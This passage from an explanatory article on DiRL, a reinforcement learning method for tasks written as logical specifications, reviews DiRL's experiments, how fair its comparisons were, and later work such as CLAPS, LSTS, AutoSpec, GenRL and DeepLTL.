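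Yang and colleagues classify the 2019 SPECTRL language as finitary, which is right for tasks with a time limit. But DiRL's formal definitions use infinite trajectories and set no deadline. A robot that has not reached S3 might still reach it later, no matter how much time has passed, so the nine-room formula is not finitary. In the nine-room experiments, each practice run for an edge lasted 20 steps, which in effect imposes a deadline.

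Even with a deadline, DiRL has no PAC guarantee. The theory above assumes finitely many states and actions, but DiRL uses neural networks in continuous environments. Even if the cart example were a small, finite environment, DiRL would still return the 45% route, no matter how many samples it had.

### Certified policies on the same graph

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) presented CLAPS, which learns policies for SPECTRL tasks and proves that they succeed with at least a certain probability. CLAPS uses DiRL's abstract graph, but to do so with this guarantee, it needs the equation that governs the agent's motion and the distribution of the random noise.

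For each edge, CLAPS trains a policy and a second neural network that assigns a non-negative number V to every state. V must be at most 1 wherever the subtask can begin and at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is greater than 1. Until the agent reaches its target, V must fall on average at each step. Such a quantity has at most a 1/λ chance of ever rising from 1 to λ, so the policy reaches its target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. Žikelić and colleagues tighten this bound by also counting the steps the agent would need to reach an unsafe state. In one of their examples, with λ = 10, the bound rises from 90% to 91.8%.

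These bounds hold from every state in the starting region, so they don't depend on how the agent arrived. CLAPS can therefore multiply them along a path and keep the best product for each vertex. This avoids the problem that the cart's two routes cause for DiRL. The drawback is that each bound has to cover the worst starting state, which may be one the agent rarely visits.

Žikelić and colleagues tested CLAPS on a version of the nine rooms with random noise in the robot's motion. When they tried to certify a single policy for the whole journey, they got no guarantee. CLAPS found a path of three edges with certified bounds of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which gave a guarantee of 33.0% for the whole task. The true success rate may be much higher, and none of the trajectories they plotted touched a wall. CLAPS returns no policy if it can't certify any path at the probability the user asks for.

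## How well did DiRL work, and what have later studies found?

In the 2021 experiments, DiRL learned long tasks on which all five rival methods failed. Other groups have since confirmed its advantage over reward machines, but they also found that DiRL can waste training on unpromising subtasks and often fails when a subgoal region contains places where the agent gets stuck.

### The 2021 tasks

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DiRL in two simulated environments. In the first, a robot moves through a grid of rooms separated by thick walls with doors. The state is the robot's position, and each action sets its speed and direction. The robot's motion is deterministic, so only its starting position is random.

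Five of the tasks use nine rooms:

1. Go to the top-left room, then return to the start.
2. Go to the top-left or the bottom-right room.
3. Do task 2, then go to the top-right room.
4. Go to the top-left room while avoiding the obstacle.
5. Do task 4 or go to the bottom-right room, then go to the top-right room.

Task 5 is almost the same as the running example. Task 3 has no obstacle, so both corners are equally easy to reach, but walls still block the direct route from the bottom-right corner to the top-right.

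Another five tasks use 16 rooms and are made up of "segments". In each segment, the robot must travel from one corner of a rectangle to the room at the opposite corner, passing through either of the other two corners and without touching an obstacle. The shortest task is half a segment, which ends when the robot reaches either of those two intermediate corners, and the longest is four segments. Each full segment adds four edges to the abstract graph, so the five graphs have 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 edges.

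The second environment, Fetch, is a robot arm that handles a block on a table. Its state has 25 dimensions, including the positions of the gripper and the block. Pick-and-place has four subgoals, in which the arm moves the gripper to the block, grips it, lifts it and then takes it to a goal position. The goal position is random in one task and fixed in another. In a third task, the arm lifts the block and then takes it through either of two pairs of positions. Jothimurugan and colleagues ran each experiment ten times in the rooms and five times with the arm.

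### DiRL against five other methods

Three of the five rival methods were the 2019 SPECTRL tool and the reward-machine algorithms QRM and HRM. The fourth expresses the task as a formula in TLTL, a variant of linear temporal logic for robot tasks, and trains a single policy on a score for how well a run satisfies the formula. That policy doesn't track which subgoals the robot has reached. The fifth, R-AVI, is a hierarchical method that Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur had published earlier in 2021. Like DiRL, it plans over subgoal regions and learns policies for moving between them.

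In the 16 rooms with all doors open, DiRL learned all five tasks, while no other method learned a task longer than one segment. DiRL also learned all five when some doors were blocked, which left fewer routes that satisfied the formula. In the nine rooms, most methods did reasonably well on tasks 2 and 4. DiRL and R-AVI both learned task 3, the one with two equally easy corners, but only DiRL learned task 5.

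With the robot arm, DiRL learned all three tasks and the other methods were ineffective. DiRL took somewhat longer to learn the task with a choice of paths. In a 2025 tutorial, the four researchers who developed DiRL say that pick-and-place took under 400,000 samples, or steps in the simulator. That fits one of the training amounts they tested, since four edges with 2,000 practice runs of 40 steps each come to 320,000 steps. Two of the three arm tasks are plain sequences with only one path, so DiRL's advantage there must come from training the subtasks separately rather than from choosing a better path.

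Jothimurugan and colleagues also found that the number of samples DiRL needed for a given success rate grew roughly linearly with the number of edges. This is partly by design, because DiRL gives each edge it trains the same number of practice runs. The more important finding is that longer tasks didn't need many more samples per edge, even though errors add up along a path. To succeed 80% of the time, a one-segment policy with two edges needs an average success rate of about 89% per edge, while a four-segment policy with eight edges needs about 97%.

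The growth is linear in the number of edges, not in the length of the formula. In these tasks the two grow together because every segment adds the same number of edges. The 2021 experiments include no task like the delivery of parts to benches, where the number of edges grows much faster than the length of the formula.

### How fair was the comparison?

To help the other methods, Jothimurugan and colleagues wrote the reward machines by hand and gave them continuous rewards instead of sparse ones. They also made the other methods' practice runs longer, so that each run had time to finish the whole task. If a DiRL run for one edge lasted m steps and the longest path had d edges, a run for the other methods lasted m × d steps plus a margin.

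R-AVI received the subgoal regions and the abstract graph that DiRL had built. Its plotted score was also generous because it counted every run that reached the final region, even if the run didn't satisfy the rest of the formula. R-AVI requires non-overlapping subgoal regions, so Jothimurugan and colleagues ran it only on tasks that had them.

The comparison also favoured DiRL in other ways. DiRL could start practice from any state the robot had already reached, while SPECTRL, TLTL and the reward-machine methods had to work through the earlier subtasks in every practice run. DiRL also returns a policy only when its search ends, so each point on its learning curve comes from a separate training session with a different limit on practice runs per edge. The curve leaves out the practice runs used to find the right limit. In the nine rooms, for example, the tested limits began at 3,000, 6,000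 and 12,000 practice runs per edge. A user who tried these in order and succeeded only at 12,000 would have used 21,000 practice runs per edge.

Jothimurugan and colleagues explain why the rival methods failed. Most of the tasks require memory, which TLTL's policy lacks. SPECTRL neither splits the learning problem into simpler ones nor plans at the level of subtasks. QRM and HRM probably failed because they also lack such planning. R-AVI does plan, but it retrains all its edge policies several times from different starting distributions, while DiRL trains each edge at most once.

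These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't separate the causes. Doing so would require an ablation, which removes one part of DiRL at a time, such as training from the arrival distribution. The comparison with R-AVI is the closest to this, because both methods had the same graph. R-AVI's success on task 3 suggests that planning over the graph can be enough to avoid the wrong corner, even without DiRL's training order. Its failure on longer tasks suggests that how a method trains the edges matters more as the graph grows.

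### The fixed budget per edge

DiRL uses its full training budget on every edge it trains, even one that is impossible to complete. At the largest setting in the nine-room experiments, it uses 600,000 steps (30,000 runs of 20 steps) on an edge such as S2 → S3, where a wall blocks the way. In *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shukla, Wright and colleagues (2024) criticized this waste and pointed out that the user has to know how hard the subtasks are to set a sensible budget.

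Their alternative, LSTS, trains policies for the available subtasks in short bursts. It keeps a score Q for each subtask and usually picks the one with the highest score, but sometimes picks at random. After a burst with average return g, it changes the subtask's score to αg + (1 − α)Q, where α sets how much the latest result counts. When a policy is reliable enough and has stopped improving, LSTS moves on to the edges that follow. It drops any unfinished subtasks that would lead only to the vertex it has just reached.

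Shukla and colleagues compared the methods on a grid where the agent must pick up either of two keys, open a door and reach a goal without touching lava. One key is much farther from the door than the other. They also tested a modified DiRL that stops training an edge once its policy meets the same standard as in LSTS. These are averages over ten trials:

| Method | Steps (millions) | Success rate |
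|---|---|---|
| LSTS | 2.72 | 96% |
| DiRL with the stopping rule | 4.06 | 95% |
| DiRL | 5.47 | 94% |
| QRM | 50 | 5% |

LSTS needed about half as many steps as DiRL, a much smaller saving than the "orders of magnitude" that Shukla and colleagues claim over DiRL and the other methods. The stopping rule alone removes about half of the difference, so much of the waste comes from the fixed budget and is easy to avoid. The table also supports the 2021 result, since a separate group found that DiRL learned a task on which QRM almost always failed.

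Despite this saving, LSTS may choose a less reliable path than DiRL, because it searches for one that is good enough, while DiRL searches for the most reliable one. If the required success rate is 90% and LSTS first finds a path that works 91% of the time, it may drop the subtasks on another path that would have reached 99%. Shukla and colleagues suggest sampling such subtasks less often instead of dropping them, but leave this to future work.

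In two robot simulations, LSTS again learned faster than DiRL with the stopping rule. It reached the target success rate 2 million steps sooner when a wheeled robot had to collect a key, and 500,000 steps sooner when an arm had to push two objects. In the largest test, a search-and-rescue task with 24 possible paths, LSTS succeeded 87% of the time. A fixed budget could be especially wasteful with so many paths, but the reported results for this task don't include DiRL.

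### Trap states

More training can't fix a subgoal region that is partly a dead end. Suppose a robot must reach a region M and then a goal, but part of M is a trap it can't leave. The edge policy for M succeeds as soon as the robot enters any part of the region, so it may learn to enter the trap if that is easier. If 80% of arrivals are in the trap, the next policy can succeed at most 20% of the time. DiRL gives the next edge a high cost and looks for another path, but a task that is a plain sequence of subgoals has no other path.

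AutoSpec, the repair method that Ambadkar and colleagues developed, runs on top of an algorithm such as DiRL. When an edge policy succeeds less often than the user requires, AutoSpec collects sample runs and uses them to change the graph. Ambadkar and colleagues tested the changes in nine-room environments, each designed to contain a particular flaw:

| Change to the graph | Success before | Success after |
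|---|---|---|
| Shrink the target region to the part that runs actually reach | 15% | 85% |
| Forbid the area where runs tend to break the constraint | 30% | 75% |
| Add a subgoal halfway along successful runs | 20% | 90% |
| Shrink the starting region to states from which runs succeed | 40% | 80% |

The change in the first row removed a trap. If all four fail, AutoSpec tries a detour through another subgoal already in the graph. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every trajectory that satisfies the changed graph also satisfies the original, so the repair can't make the task easier by dropping a requirement. AutoSpec may still fail to find a repair that exists.

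The next task was larger, with 100 rooms and eight edges, and the agent had to choose between two subgoals at two separate stages. DiRL's success rate rose from near 0% to about 60% with AutoSpec. LSTS did worse because it spread its practice over so many edges that it never learned the last ones. AutoSpec needs successful runs to work from, and there were none on those edges.

Shukla and colleagues found that a fixed budget wastes steps on bad edges, but it also ensures that a difficult edge gets enough practice to produce some successes. The test doesn't show that DiRL can solve such tasks alone, since it also failed before the repairs. LSTS might also have done better with more practice. Ambadkar and colleagues mention training lengths of 80,000 to 120,000 steps, while LSTS used 2.72 million in its original study, on a different grid task.

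In another test, they randomised the positions of the subgoals and put a door between each pair of neighbouring rooms with probability 0.5. Over five such layouts, DiRL alone levelled off at a success rate of about 20%. With AutoSpec it reached about 60% according to the main text, or about 50% according to the appendix. They calculated the plotted rates by multiplying the success rates along the best path, rather than by running the whole task. In four of the five layouts, the main obstacle was an exit from a central region that every path had to cross. The success rate for that exit often fell to 10–15%, and AutoSpec's repairs raised it to 50–70%. The repairs also increased the average computing time from about 240 to 390 seconds.

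### New tasks without new training

DiRL trains its policies for one specification. If the user writes a new specification, even a policy for a subtask that appeared in the old one may not work, because the robot may now start that subtask in states the policy wasn't trained on.

Subramanian, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications*, addressed families of tasks that change in regular steps. Bansal is a co-author. One example is a robot arm that takes blocks from one tower and stacks them on another, where each block requires a slightly different movement. All tasks in a family have the same abstract graph, apart from the exact regions. For each edge, their method, GenRL, learns a policy for the first task and a rule that turns the network for one task into the network for the next:

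w′ = aw + b

Here w is a weight in the current network and w′ is the same weight in the next one. GenRL learns separate values of a and b for each weight. With a = 1.1 and b = 0.02, a weight that starts at 0.5 becomes 0.57 in the next task and 0.647 in the one after. GenRL also learns when to switch paths. For example, it might use one intermediate goal for the first five tasks and another for the rest.

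Subramanian and colleagues trained GenRL on the top four blocks of an eight-block tower, and it then moved the other four without more training. On a simple navigation problem where the start and the goal shifted together, it solved only four unseen tasks, while an older method that uses one policy for the whole family of tasks solved eight. The team has not yet scaled GenRL to environments with many state and action dimensions.

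Other methods aim to handle new formulas built from familiar subgoals. Xu and Fekri (2024), in *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning*, train a planner that handles unseen SPECTRL tasks without retraining. It picks the next subtask and estimates the reward available from the rest of the task, and the agent's policy uses this estimate. In one example, a robot must visit a red ball and then a blue one behind a locked door. A policy trained only to reach the red ball, as a DiRL edge policy would be, leaves the key behind, and the robot has to go back for it.

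*DeepLTL* (2024), by Jackermeier and Abate, also takes later subgoals into account. It trains a policy that receives an encoding of a whole sequence of subgoals, so the policy can attempt a new formula in linear temporal logic without further training. DeepLTL also handles never-ending tasks, which SPECTRL can't express. In one test in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026), DeepLTL succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 93% for a newer method, StructLTL, and 18% for an earlier one, LTL2Action.

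Recent benchmarks focus on this kind of generalisation. *SpecRLBench* (2026) compares five methods designed for unseen formulas, including DeepLTL, but doesn't test DiRL. Another benchmark, *Jaxolotl* (2026), includes GenZ-LTL, whose policy, like those in DiRL, accounts for only the current subgoal. On one never-ending task, GenZ-LTL completed an average of 9.8 cycles per run, against 6.8 for DeepLTL. Without a step that simplifies what the agent observes, GenZ-LTL completed 6.9, so nearly all of its lead came from that step.
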